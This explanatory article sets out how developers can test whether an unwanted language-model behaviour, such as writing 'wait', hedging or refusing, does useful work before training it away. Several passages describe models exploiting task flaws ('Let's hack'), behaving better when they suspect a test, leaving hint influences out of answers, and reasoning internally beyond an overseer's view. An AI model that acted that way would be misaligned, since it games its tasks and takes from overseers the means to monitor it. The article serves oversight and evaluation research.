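# How to tell whether an unwanted model behaviour is load-bearing before training it away

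## What it means for an unwanted behaviour to be load-bearing

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on 800 correct maths solutions that contained almost no words of doubt such as "wait" and "maybe". The model's score on AIME 2024, a demanding American competition for school students, fell from 54.8% to 20.2%.

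An unwanted behaviour is load-bearing when removing it worsens something worth keeping. That may be accuracy, safety, calibration (the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right) or an overseer's ability to catch misconduct. Developers of language models regularly find behaviours they want to remove, such as hedging where a plain answer would do, refusing harmless requests, reasoning for pages, or breaking off in the middle of a solution to write "wait". Further training can make any of these rarer, but some are useful in ways that become visible only once they are gone. Developers can often find out whether a behaviour is load-bearing before they commit to training it away.

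### Training, reasoning and the tools for looking inside

A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Developers then refine the model, mostly by two methods that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further to reproduce chosen examples token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so it learns their style as well as their content. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the training procedure rewards the good ones and penalises the bad. The reward may depend on what human raters prefer or on an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is right.

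Reasoning models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When the reward depends only on the answer, training does not directly require this text to be tidy, honest or even necessary. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training then changes the text only through its connection with answers that earn reward.

A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, which pass through a stack of layers. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations. Ablation means removing or blocking one component, token type or internal direction to see what changes. Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, to strengthen or weaken a property.

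Probing, ablation and steering support claims of different strength. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care over what one may conclude from the presence of information in a network. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the network, but *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that only an intervention can show that the model uses it. Even an ablation that changes nothing does not settle whether the model uses the information, because the same information may survive in directions that the ablation did not touch. According to the textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on the inputs tried, and steering suggests that it is sufficient in a given context. Both can push a model into internal states that it would never reach by itself, so a change in behaviour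 may result from the disruption itself.

### A difference between two measurements

The definition of load-bearing comes down to a subtraction. Take some measure M on which higher is better, and compute

Δ = M(with the behaviour) − M(without the behaviour).

If Δ is clearly positive, the behaviour is load-bearing for that measure. If Δ is close to zero, the behaviour can be removed with little effect on the measure, and if it is negative, the behaviour was doing harm. In the AIME example, Δ is 54.8 − 20.2, or 34.6 points. But Δ includes the effect of everything that changed between the two measurements. Kim and colleagues' low-doubt solutions were also about a sixth as long as the ones the model wrote unaided, so the 34.6 points reflect both less doubt and less reasoning.

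The value of Δ for a given behaviour varies, most obviously with the choice of measure. Training that removes hedges could leave accuracy unchanged but ruin calibration. Words that express doubt have a mixed record. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) counted an average of 106 "thinking tokens" per response, more than a third of them "wait", and concluded that reasoning often runs more efficiently without them. Removing "wait" could be right for a team that wants short responses and wrong for one that wants high scores on unfamiliar competition problems.

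The tasks matter at least as much. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly with written reasoning, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the answer is still right, the corrupted step did not determine it. Gemma-2-9B-IT followed the bad step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks. Jia and Mu had corrupted the two sets in different ways, which could account for some of the gap, so they also tried numerical errors on both. The rate then reached 64.5% on the harder set's multistep arithmetic. Their test measures how much damage a wrong step does, which is close to, but not quite the same as, how much a right step helps.

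A model's answer can depend less on its written reasoning as the task gets harder. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two small models lookup puzzles about invented words, in which each answer depends on a chain of two to six facts. They then changed one step of the model's written reasoning to name a different entity, after working out which wrong answer should follow. For the smaller model, swapping the step's internal activations produced the predicted answer 68.4% of the time on two-fact puzzles but only 29.7% on six-fact ones. For the larger model, the rate hardly changed with difficulty.

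The same experiment shows how much the result can depend on the method. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the visible text of a step, the larger model switched to the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced the activations at that step, it switched in 76.9%. When they inserted the same activations at a random position, as a control for the effect of intervening at all, it switched in 11.3%. One plausible reason for the gap between the first two figures is that an edited step stays in the text, where the model can reread it and follow it.

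Finally, Δ depends on how far the suppression goes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows that the usual ways of deleting a component, such as setting it to zero or to its average value, remove different amounts of its signal. It also describes counterweights, parts of the network that oppose a component during normal operation. As the component's signal weakens, so does the opposition, and the output changes less than it otherwise would. This happened in 52 of the 81 internal directions examined across four models, so a small effect can hide a large contribution. The evidence concerns single directions in a true-or-false task, which is very different from a behaviour such as hedging. But the degree of suppression also matters for whole behaviours. In one of Kim and colleagues' models, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced expressions of doubt and left scores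 largely stable, while a method that reduced them further lowered scores.

### Who would lose by the removal

A behaviour can help the model solve problems, the user who relies on the answer, or the overseer who reads the reasoning. It often helps one of these without helping the others, so a test that checks for only one benefit can miss the loss of another.

A chain of thought helps a model solve problems because it lets early layers use results from late ones. While a model computes a single token, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down and then reads it. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. If the chain is too short, the model cannot solve some problems.

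The user usually sees only the answer, so a signal of when to trust it helps. If two models are right equally often, but one says "I don't know" mainly where it would have been wrong, its users know what to check. A test that measures only accuracy might well score that hedge as a failure to answer.

Monitorability is how well an overseer, either a person or another program, can detect misconduct by reading a model's chain of thought. Models that exploit a flaw in a task often write this outright, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues distinguish the *necessity* of thinking aloud, where the model cannot do the task otherwise, from a mere *propensity* to do so. Propensity is the harder case when training a behaviour away, because the model could stop thinking aloud and still solve every problem as well as before. The overseer would then lose a source of evidence, and an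 accuracy test would not detect the loss.

An overseer who reads a model's chain of thought can see influences that the answer shown to the user leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a reasoning model's chain of thought acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint, and in 55.4% of them the answer did not mention that influence. Showing that a model needs its reasoning to reach an answer also does not establish that the reasoning is useful for oversight. In a difficult medical diagnosis task from *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), the model needed its chain of thought and the patient's sex strongly affected its answers, but the reasoning almost never mentioned that influence.

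### Vestigial behaviour, and why training leaves it behind

Some behaviours do nothing for the model. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph (2025) uses the biological term "vestigial" for patterns of reasoning that accompanied reward during training but now serve no purpose. His evidence includes a loan-approval experiment in which a trained model could mostly apply the rewarded rule without writing any reasoning. The term also fits any other behaviour that training once reinforced but that no longer helps the model.

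The cause lies in how reinforcement learning hands out credit. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts one problem several times, and each attempt receives

credit = its own reward − the average reward of the group.

Suppose one attempt in four succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. The successful attempt gets a credit of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that when reward depends only on the final outcome, every token in an attempt receives the same credit. In the successful attempt, the decisive step and the "hmm" before it both get 0.75. Over many problems, a filler word that turns up equally often in successes and failures gains about as much credit as it loses. A word that turns up more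 often in successes becomes more frequent, whether or not it helped produce them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that the older algorithm PPO instead estimates credit for each token separately.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, compares this to an athlete who wins a few important games in red socks and then wears them to every important game. On this comparison, removing words that the model thinks with should hurt performance a great deal, while removing words that are like the socks should hurt it slightly or not at all. Jozdien, a researcher commenting under the post, expects a small loss even when the removed tokens are strange and apparently meaningless, and adds that it is hard to tell whether such a loss occurs because the tokens were slightly useful or because the model is not used to working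 without them.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clear example of a useless habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. The reward scored outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Mentions then rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs where nobody had asked for that personality as in outputs where someone had. Reusing such outputs as fine-tuning examples can entrench a habit, since fine-tuning trains the model to copy whatever the examples contain. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. Mentioning goblins probably doesn't help with any task, though the account includes no test of whether anything else changed when the mentions stopped.

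A single chain of thought can contain both useful reasoning and leftovers that don't help. Valmeekam et al. (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, found that reinforcement learning made a model's solutions more accurate without making its written reasoning any more valid. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work in which researchers cut out half of the reasoning and performance barely suffered, though this doesn't show that the other half could be cut too.

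A behaviour can also be both vestigial and load-bearing, because "vestigial" refers only to its use to the model. Biddulph suggests that leftover reasoning may still inform an overseer by preserving what the model used to think about. Training that reasoning away might therefore weaken oversight, even though the model no longer needs it to solve problems.

### Two ways to be wrong

A developer who removes a useful behaviour may not notice the loss. Scores on the training tasks can hold steady or rise while performance on unfamiliar tasks falls, as happened in some of Kim and colleagues' trials. Accuracy scores also do not measure what users or overseers lose.

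The opposite mistake is to keep a harmful behaviour because it might serve some useful function, which could be said of almost any behaviour. People with harmless requests then continue to be refused, and someone continues to pay for pages of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues want developers to protect readable chains of thought, but they accept that this caution has a drawback. They consider it plausible that training on the reasoning itself could make models substantially safer, and that a firm promise to preserve chains of thought in their present form would rule out such methods. They write that developers might decide a small loss in monitorability was justified if such a method brought a dramatic improvement.

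## Listing what the behaviour might do and choosing what to measure

A developer who suspects that a behaviour is useless should first list what it might be doing and what results would count for and against each possibility. The list has to come before any testing, because most people can find a story that fits results they have already seen. Suppose a team removes the phrase "I'm not certain, but" and accuracy holds. Someone who always thought the phrase was filler will take that as proof, unless the team has already listed telling users that the model is unsure as a possible function.

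| What the behaviour might do | Result that counts for it | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Carry computation | Accuracy falls without it, most of all on hard or unfamiliar tasks | Accuracy holds, on hard and unfamiliar tasks too |
| Inform the user | Answers that contain it are wrong more often than the rest, and calibration worsens without it | Answers are right equally often with and without it |
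| Inform an overseer | A monitor catches less of the misconduct that testers know is there | A monitor catches just as much |
| Block harm | The model complies with more harmful requests | The model complies with more harmless requests but no more harmful ones |
| Distort the tests | Conduct on tests changes and moves closer to conduct in ordinary use | Conduct on tests stays the same |
| Do nothing | No measure changes by an amount that matters, in tests able to detect such a change | Some measure clearly worsens |

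Several of these can be true at once. For example, writing "wait" might help a model catch its own mistake and also show an overseer where the model changed course.

Distorting the tests differs from the other possible effects because a worse score after training can mean that the test has become more accurate. Some models' reasoning includes remarks that a scenario looks like a test, and these models may then behave better than they otherwise would. If the safety score worsens once the remarks stop, the remarks may have been preventing harm, or the old score may have overstated the model's safety. Only evidence from ordinary use, or from tests that the model does not recognise, can show which explanation is right.

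### Why a score falls, and why it may not

A score can fall after suppression even if the behaviour wasn't doing anything useful, because the suppression may also have hit a mechanism that the behaviour shares with something else. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found the set of large components that a model relied on for each of six tasks, such as addition and science questions, and then set the output of those components to zero. Accuracy fell. But with one of their two methods for finding the components, zeroing a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than zeroing another task's set, and the sets consisted largely of the same components. A researcher who had zeroed only the addition set might have concluded that its components were specific to addition. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, so the problem was partly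 that the components were too large.

A word can also serve more than one purpose. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, set the probability of "thinking tokens" to zero and found that maths scores fell substantially. These tokens included "Hmm" and "Wait", but also "So" and "Therefore", which often introduce a conclusion. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, deliberately left "so" off their list of 50 words of hesitation and redirection. They made the listed words less likely without banning them, and accuracy held or improved on average. The two studies also used different models and suppression strengths, so the word lists may not fully explain the different results. Still, a team that blocks "So" along with "Wait" can't conclude that any loss in accuracy came from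 suppressing doubt.

The intervention itself can also do damage. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) notes that steering a model too strongly can make its text less fluent and cause other side effects. Deleting a component has a subtler problem, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls spoofing. The value that replaces the component's output can give the rest of the network false information. The measured loss then includes the effect of that false information as well as of the missing information, which makes the component look more important than it is.

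A score that stays the same is at least as hard to interpret as one that falls. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* made eight words, including "wait", "maybe" and "but", less likely. Responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, yet accuracy barely changed at any difficulty level of MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The words may have served no purpose, at least for those problems, or the model may have another way of doing the same work. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models can recover reasoning steps internally when a prompt suppresses the written ones, which would preserve accuracy but leave an overseer unable to read those steps.

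The behaviour may also have come back in other words. A model that can no longer write "wait" can write "let me check that again". *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) compares milder and stronger ways of suppressing reasoning. The mildest turns off the model's thinking mode. Stronger versions add an instruction not to explain, or not to reason at all, and another begins the answer with "The answer is", so that the model has to continue from there. Turning off the thinking mode does not prevent the model from reasoning in its ordinary answer. A tester therefore has to look throughout the output for anything that serves the same purpose as the original behaviour, since a count of the banned word will fall to zero whether or not the behaviour has come back.

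Finally, the behaviour may do something that nobody measured. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction meant to make the company's coding assistant less wordy. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss. After users complained about quality, the company removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the limit four days after release.

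Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a larger gap when using steering to strengthen or weaken seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, in four models. One version of the experiment allowed only settings that appeared to lower scores by no more than 3 points on any of three protected benchmarks. Accuracy on grade-school maths, which was not one of the three, still fell by 10.24 points on average, and someone checking only the protected benchmarks would have had no reason to suspect it. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the maths test had only 64 questions and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 settings.

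### Sham controls and matched neutral behaviours

A sham control is an equally strong intervention on something irrelevant. It measures the damage done by intervening at all, which the tester then subtracts. Li and Subramani's version compares the components of interest with a random set of the same size and the same mix of types:

necessity = (accuracy after the sham − accuracy after the real deletion) ÷ accuracy of the intact model.

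Suppose the intact model scores 80%, the real deletion lowers this to 60%, and the sham deletion lowers it to 74%. Any deletion of that size would lose six of the 20 points, so necessity is (74 − 60) ÷ 80, or 0.175.

It is hard to decide what "equally strong" means. For steering, Raj used three kinds of sham. Random directions of the same length rule out the size of the push as the explanation. Directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels rule out the examples and the procedure. The most demanding shams were random directions scaled until they disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did. The real directions shifted the target behaviour by an average of 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1, while all three kinds of sham left it almost unchanged. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) used only random directions, in a single run,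 to check a direction that controls whether a model declines to answer. It also found no clear systematic change, which is reassuring but rules out fewer alternative explanations than Raj's three shams.

Lotfi and colleagues compared the effects of penalising different lists of 50 tokens in a small model that they had compressed to various degrees. Penalising words of hesitation shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% with no loss of accuracy. Penalising random tokens had almost no effect, while penalising mathematical and formatting tokens lowered accuracy by up to 9.5% and lengthened the reasoning by up to 41%. Random tokens are a weak control if the model would seldom have written them anyway, because penalising them barely changes the text. A fairer comparison uses neutral words that are about as common as the suspect ones and appear in similar places.

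The same idea works for whole behaviours. If a team uses a prompt or a round of training to remove hedges, it can run a sham by using the same method to remove something equally frequent that nobody believes is useful, such as a closing "I hope this helps". If accuracy falls by the same amount, the method itself probably caused the fall. The team should also look separately at the questions on which the model never hedged, because losing a hedge cannot explain worse answers there. If scores on those questions fall too, and fall further than under the sham, the suppression has probably affected something that hedging shares with other abilities. If scores fall only on the questions that used to draw a hedge, and do not fall under the sham, that is good evidence that hedging served a function.

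When the suspect behaviour is a long stretch of text, the neutral match should be equally long. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability of a model's answer after its own reasoning with the probability after reasoning of the same length from an unrelated task. For example, a question about a binary pattern might be paired with reasoning about calendar dates. If the answer stays just as likely, the model did not need the content of its reasoning, though it may still have used the extra tokens for computation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) provides some evidence that extra tokens matter even without meaningful content. It studied a model whose reasoning kept the effects of harmful training out of its answers. Meaningless text in place of the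 reasoning seemed to hide about half as much of those effects, though Kaplan considers that estimate less certain.

These controls don't help much when the score holds, since there is no loss to explain. The tester then needs a case where the right result is known. Liu and colleagues built such cases by training models to have specific faults, for example by giving a model the correct answer in the prompt and training it to write out reasoning it no longer needed. Kaplan trained models on medical advice with a rising share of harmful examples, to see how small a shift the test could detect. Kaplan also compared two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. If a test misses a deliberately planted loss, then its failure to find a loss elsewhere is weak evidence that a behaviour is vestigial.

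### Measures for the user and the overseer

To find out what a hedge does for users, a tester needs a measure of calibration, and so needs the model's confidence as a number. One way is to ask the model for a percentage with each answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and compares the confidence of each group with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

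Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It is 90% confident in 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It is 30% confident in the other 40 and gets 12 right, which is 30%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, where 0 would be perfect calibration.

The Brier score is the average, over individual answers, of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is again better. In the example, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 30%, each right answer adds 0.49 and each wrong one adds 0.09. The total for the 100 answers is 18.6, so the Brier score is 0.186.

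Both ECE and the Brier score are worth computing. Suppose training leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes it report 60% confidence every time. If it is right 60 times in 100, its ECE improves to zero, but users can no longer tell the 60 fairly safe answers from the 40 doubtful ones. The Brier score rises to 0.24, reflecting this loss. Since lower is better on both measures, the subtraction for Δ must be reversed, to the score without the behaviour minus the score with it.

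For the overseer, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose a score that they call g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of clean runs that it doesn't flag. Suppose the monitor flags 80 of 100 misbehaving runs and 45 of 900 clean runs. The score is the product of the two rates, 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. If suppression makes the reasoning less revealing and the monitor flags only 50 of the 100 misbehaving runs, the score drops to 0.475. Plain accuracy would fall only from 93.5% to 90.5%, which a busy team might overlook.

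Guan and colleagues reject accuracy and the common F1 score because both change with the proportion of runs that contain misconduct. Suppression could easily change that proportion, and either measure would then change even if the monitor spotted misconduct just as well as before. A monitor that flags every run gets a g-mean² of zero, and one that flags runs by coin toss gets 0.25. The score also depends on how capable the monitor is, so the same monitor has to read the runs from before and after suppression.

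Sometimes nobody can tell which individual runs a hint influenced. Suppose a model picks a certain option 25% of the time, and 85% of the time when the prompt hints at it. Some of those hinted answers would have been the same without the hint. Guan and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest share that the hint must have caused, which is (85 − 25) ÷ 85, or about 71%. A monitor that detects the hint's influence in at least 71% of these answers scores 1 for true positives. One that detects it in 60% scores 60 ÷ 71, or about 0.85. For true negatives, Guan and colleagues take the geometric mean of the rates with and without the hint.

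This version is sensitive to noise. In a later update, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that they had kept every problem on which the hint or other change appeared to have an effect. About half of the problems with no real effect can pass that filter by chance. Keeping only the large effects does not fix this if the same samples are also used to compute the score, because the filter favours problems whose effects chance has exaggerated. They now use 60% of the samples to choose the problems and the rest to compute the score. Under the old rule, monitorability had appeared to fall late in one training run on a test of deliberate underperformance, but under the new rule too few problems from that stage qualified to report a score.

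### Tasks and settings unlike those in training

Accuracy on the training tasks is a poor measure of how useful a behaviour is, because training teaches the model to do those tasks without it. Doubt is most useful when the first approach fails. On familiar problems the first approach usually works, so a model can stop doubting itself with little loss of accuracy, and rewarding short or confident solutions will push it to do so. Accuracy then falls on problems where the familiar method fails, as it did in the trials by Kim and colleagues. A tester therefore needs out-of-distribution tasks, meaning tasks unlike those used in training. These should require different methods, since changing only the numbers in a familiar type of problem may test very little.

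Results from one kind of task can also overstate how well a suppression works. Raj built steering directions for flattery from examples about one subject, either politics or research on language, and tested them on the other. Where the steering clearly worked on its own subject, a median of 46.5% of the effect carried over. A suppression that looks complete on the tested task may therefore leave much of the behaviour in place on other tasks, and its side effects there may be smaller too.

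The choice of settings matters as well as the choice of tasks. In Kaplan's study, the reasoning model's answers looked no worse after training on three-quarters harmful advice than after training on correct advice alone. With reasoning switched off, the model got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An operator who shortens reasoning to save money could therefore run into a problem that did not show up under the default setting. Each suspected function also needs its own score, because an average can hide changes. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of conduct did not move, although two of the seven had clearly shifted.

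### How many questions the test needs

A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample of questions. *evalci* (2026) warns that on a benchmark of a few thousand questions, a gap of 2 points between two models is frequently within the noise. To compare two versions of a model on separate sets of questions, each version needs roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

questions, where p is the accuracy and d is the smallest fall worth detecting. The 16 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. These contribute (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 8, and comparing two noisy scores doubles it. For a fall from 80% to 78%, n is 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.02², or 6,400 questions per version. Detecting a fall of 1 point would take four times as many. One year's AIME has 30 questions, so there a 2-point fall is less than one question.

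Giving both versions the same questions makes this much cheaper. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference on each question and then averaging, because much of the noise comes from some questions being harder than others, and that part cancels. If q is the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, the requirement becomes roughly

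n = 8 × (q − d²) ÷ d².

Suppose suppressing the behaviour turns 6% of answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Then q, the share of answers that change either way, is 10%, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, and about 2,000 questions are enough. If q is 20% and the net fall is the same, the test needs about 4,000. If the two versions' mistakes were independent, q would be about 33%, and giving both versions the same questions would no longer reduce the number needed.

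Even an unchanged model's answers vary between runs, because it picks its words partly at random. Running it twice shows how much of q is due to this variation, and averaging several answers to each question reduces it. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness instead, since that changes the behaviour under study. Related questions, such as several about one passage, also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Allowing for this tripled the margin of error on one reading test.

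The more things a team measures, the more likely it is to see a loss or gain that isn't there. With ten independent measures and a 5% risk on each, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 40%. A team can limit this by choosing in advance the one or two measures that will decide whether the behaviour serves each suspected function, and by retesting any surprising result on new questions. In monitorability tests, misconduct may also be too rare for the team to measure the true positive rate precisely. With 100 misbehaving runs and a true positive rate of 80%, the standard error of that rate is 4 percentage points, however many clean runs there are.

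Before testing whether a behaviour is safe to remove, a team should decide how large a loss it would accept, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Finding no clear fall isn't enough, because a small enough test will never show one. Suppose removing the behaviour lowers measured accuracy by half a point, with a standard error of half a point. The 95% interval runs from a gain of about half a point to a loss of about 1.5. A team willing to lose 2 points can conclude that the loss on that measure is acceptable, but a team willing to lose only 1 needs to test on more questions.

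## Switching the behaviour off without training: doubt words and mixed languages

The easiest tests don't change the model's weights. A tester can instruct the model not to do something, block the tokens it would use to do it, or insert the behaviour where it is missing, and then compare scores on the same questions. Researchers have tried these tests on two behaviours that seem unnecessary: expressing doubt in the chain of thought with words such as "wait", and switching between languages while reasoning. For both, some experiments found a clear drop in scores and others found little or none. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models, words and tasks.

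### How to instruct, block and insert

Telling the model to avoid a behaviour is the easiest test to set up, but the least reliable. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares telling a model to avoid reflection words with blocking those words. The instruction could make several common words, including "wait", more frequent. If accuracy does not change after an instruction, the behaviour may never have gone away, so a tester should count the words before drawing a conclusion.

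Blocking acts on the choice of the next token. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its z) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all tokens.

Setting a token's score to minus infinity makes its probability zero, and the other probabilities grow in proportion. Suppose the model gives "Wait" 60%, "So" 30% and "Let" 10%. With "Wait" blocked, "So" rises to 75% and "Let" to 25%. If "Wait" had only a 1% chance, blocking it would change almost nothing. A milder version subtracts a fixed amount from the score, which lets a tester try several strengths. Subtracting 2, for instance, would lower "Wait" from 60% to about 17%.

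Blocking a word means blocking every token that can spell it, including capitalised forms. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) call their method NoWait in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They searched each model's vocabulary for tokens containing any of 17 listed words, then removed unreasonable matches from the results by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". The manual check matters because the list includes "now" and "any", which also match "know" and "many", and a model that can't write "know" might do worse for reasons unrelated to doubt.

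*Don't Say It!* (2026), in which models play the word-guessing game Taboo, describes a more careful method. The model writes freely until it completes a word whose stem is on the forbidden list. The program then goes back to the start of that word, blocks the token the model chose there and lets the model continue.

A tester can insert a behaviour by stopping a solution partway, adding a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and letting the model continue. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) uses a variant called budget forcing, which adds "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively" where the model would have stopped reasoning. Results for the same model can differ between insertion, which tests whether the behaviour would help where it is absent, and blocking, which tests whether it helps where it already occurs.

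The main weakness of blocking words is that models use others in their place. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (a separate paper from their self-distillation study), Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) blocked nine doubt words. "Wait, let me check" became "But hold on, let me", "Perhaps" became "It's possible that", and "Alternatively" became "Another way to see this". Sometimes a paragraph break replaced the blocked word. NoWait's models behaved similarly. With the words blocked, Qwen3-32B still rejected a false root in an algebra problem and checked its solution against both original equations.

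When blocking doubt words lowers accuracy, the drop may understate how much the doubt helped, because the model still expressed some of it in other words.

### Why a model might have to write its doubt down

Kim and colleagues had language models without special training in reasoning attempt 600 maths problems eight times each. Between 50% and 83% of the incorrect answers showed what they call collapse, in which a solution loops, drifts to another problem or builds on invented theorems. In one example, Qwen3-8B-Base was still restating the same algebraic identity at step 245. Each line of such a solution can look reasonable, so no contradiction arises to make the model backtrack.

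The paper distinguishes *reactive* corrections, which follow a visible error such as an impossible angle, from *proactive* ones, in which the model questions a step when nothing has obviously gone wrong. Ordinary models corrected themselves in under 1% of attempts, nearly always reactively. In reasoning models, 22% to 35% of corrections were proactive.

A model's activations may contain some sign that a solution is in trouble. According to Kim and colleagues, this cannot guide later tokens until the model writes it down, because each new token depends only on the text so far. They call unspoken uncertainty "informationally inert". Once the model has written "Wait, is that correct?", the doubt is part of the text and later tokens can respond to it. With Y for the answer, s for the text so far and v for the expression of doubt, the claim is

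H(Y | s, v) ≤ H(Y | s),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one answer remains possible. This inequality doesn't establish much by itself, because extra information of any kind cannot raise entropy on average. The argument rests on two assumptions:

- After a solution has gone off course, ordinary steps provide a useful amount of information about the answer only if an error becomes visible.
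- While entropy is above some threshold η, every expression of doubt lowers it by at least a fixed amount δ, whether or not an error is visible.

If the model also writes a doubt expression with probability at least ρ at each step, then the expected number of steps before entropy falls to the threshold is at most

(starting entropy − η) ÷ (ρ × δ).

Suppose entropy starts at 5 bits, the threshold is 1 bit, each doubt removes half a bit, and the model expresses doubt at 2% of steps. The limit is then (5 − 1) ÷ (0.02 × 0.5), or 400 steps. Occasional doubt would bring the model to an answer even if it never detected a mistake.

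The second assumption is close to the conclusion itself, because if every doubt removes some uncertainty, enough doubts will remove nearly all of it. The proof also assumes that entropy never rises from one step to the next, which rules out a doubt that leaves the model more confused. Entropy in this framework describes the model's own belief, so low entropy means that the model has settled on an answer, which could be wrong. More doubt doesn't always help in practice either. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one form of self-distillation raised a model's use of doubt words by 70.9% while its average accuracy fell from 46.8% to 42.4%.

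"Inert" is also too strong, because unwritten doubt can still affect later tokens. Layers further on can read it directly from earlier positions. The model needs to write something down only to carry a late layer's result back to an early one. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found internal features just before "wait" that made the word more or less likely. Intervening on these features produced different kinds of reasoning, such as starting again, recalling a fact or double-checking. Writing doubt down probably makes it much easier for the model to use. This is a weaker claim than Kim and colleagues', but it is enough to make removing doubt risky.

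### Inserting doubt into failed solutions

To test the theory, Kim and colleagues collected incorrect solutions by two base models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, which rarely express doubt. They cut each solution off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length, added a short phrase and had the model continue four times. Some phrases suggested looking again and others, such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right", expressed only doubt, but none identified the mistake.

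A phrase that expressed only doubt was enough for about 15% of the failed attempts to reach the right answer. Since a fresh continuation can succeed by luck, the experiment also included continuations with no added phrase. These did worse, and the gap was largest at the 90% mark of the solution, where they almost never recovered.

The experiment had no neutral control phrase, such as "Let me continue with the next step". It needed one because many of these models' failures were loops, which any interruption might break. The experiment also used only incorrect solutions, so we can't tell from it how often the same phrase would make a model abandon a correct one.

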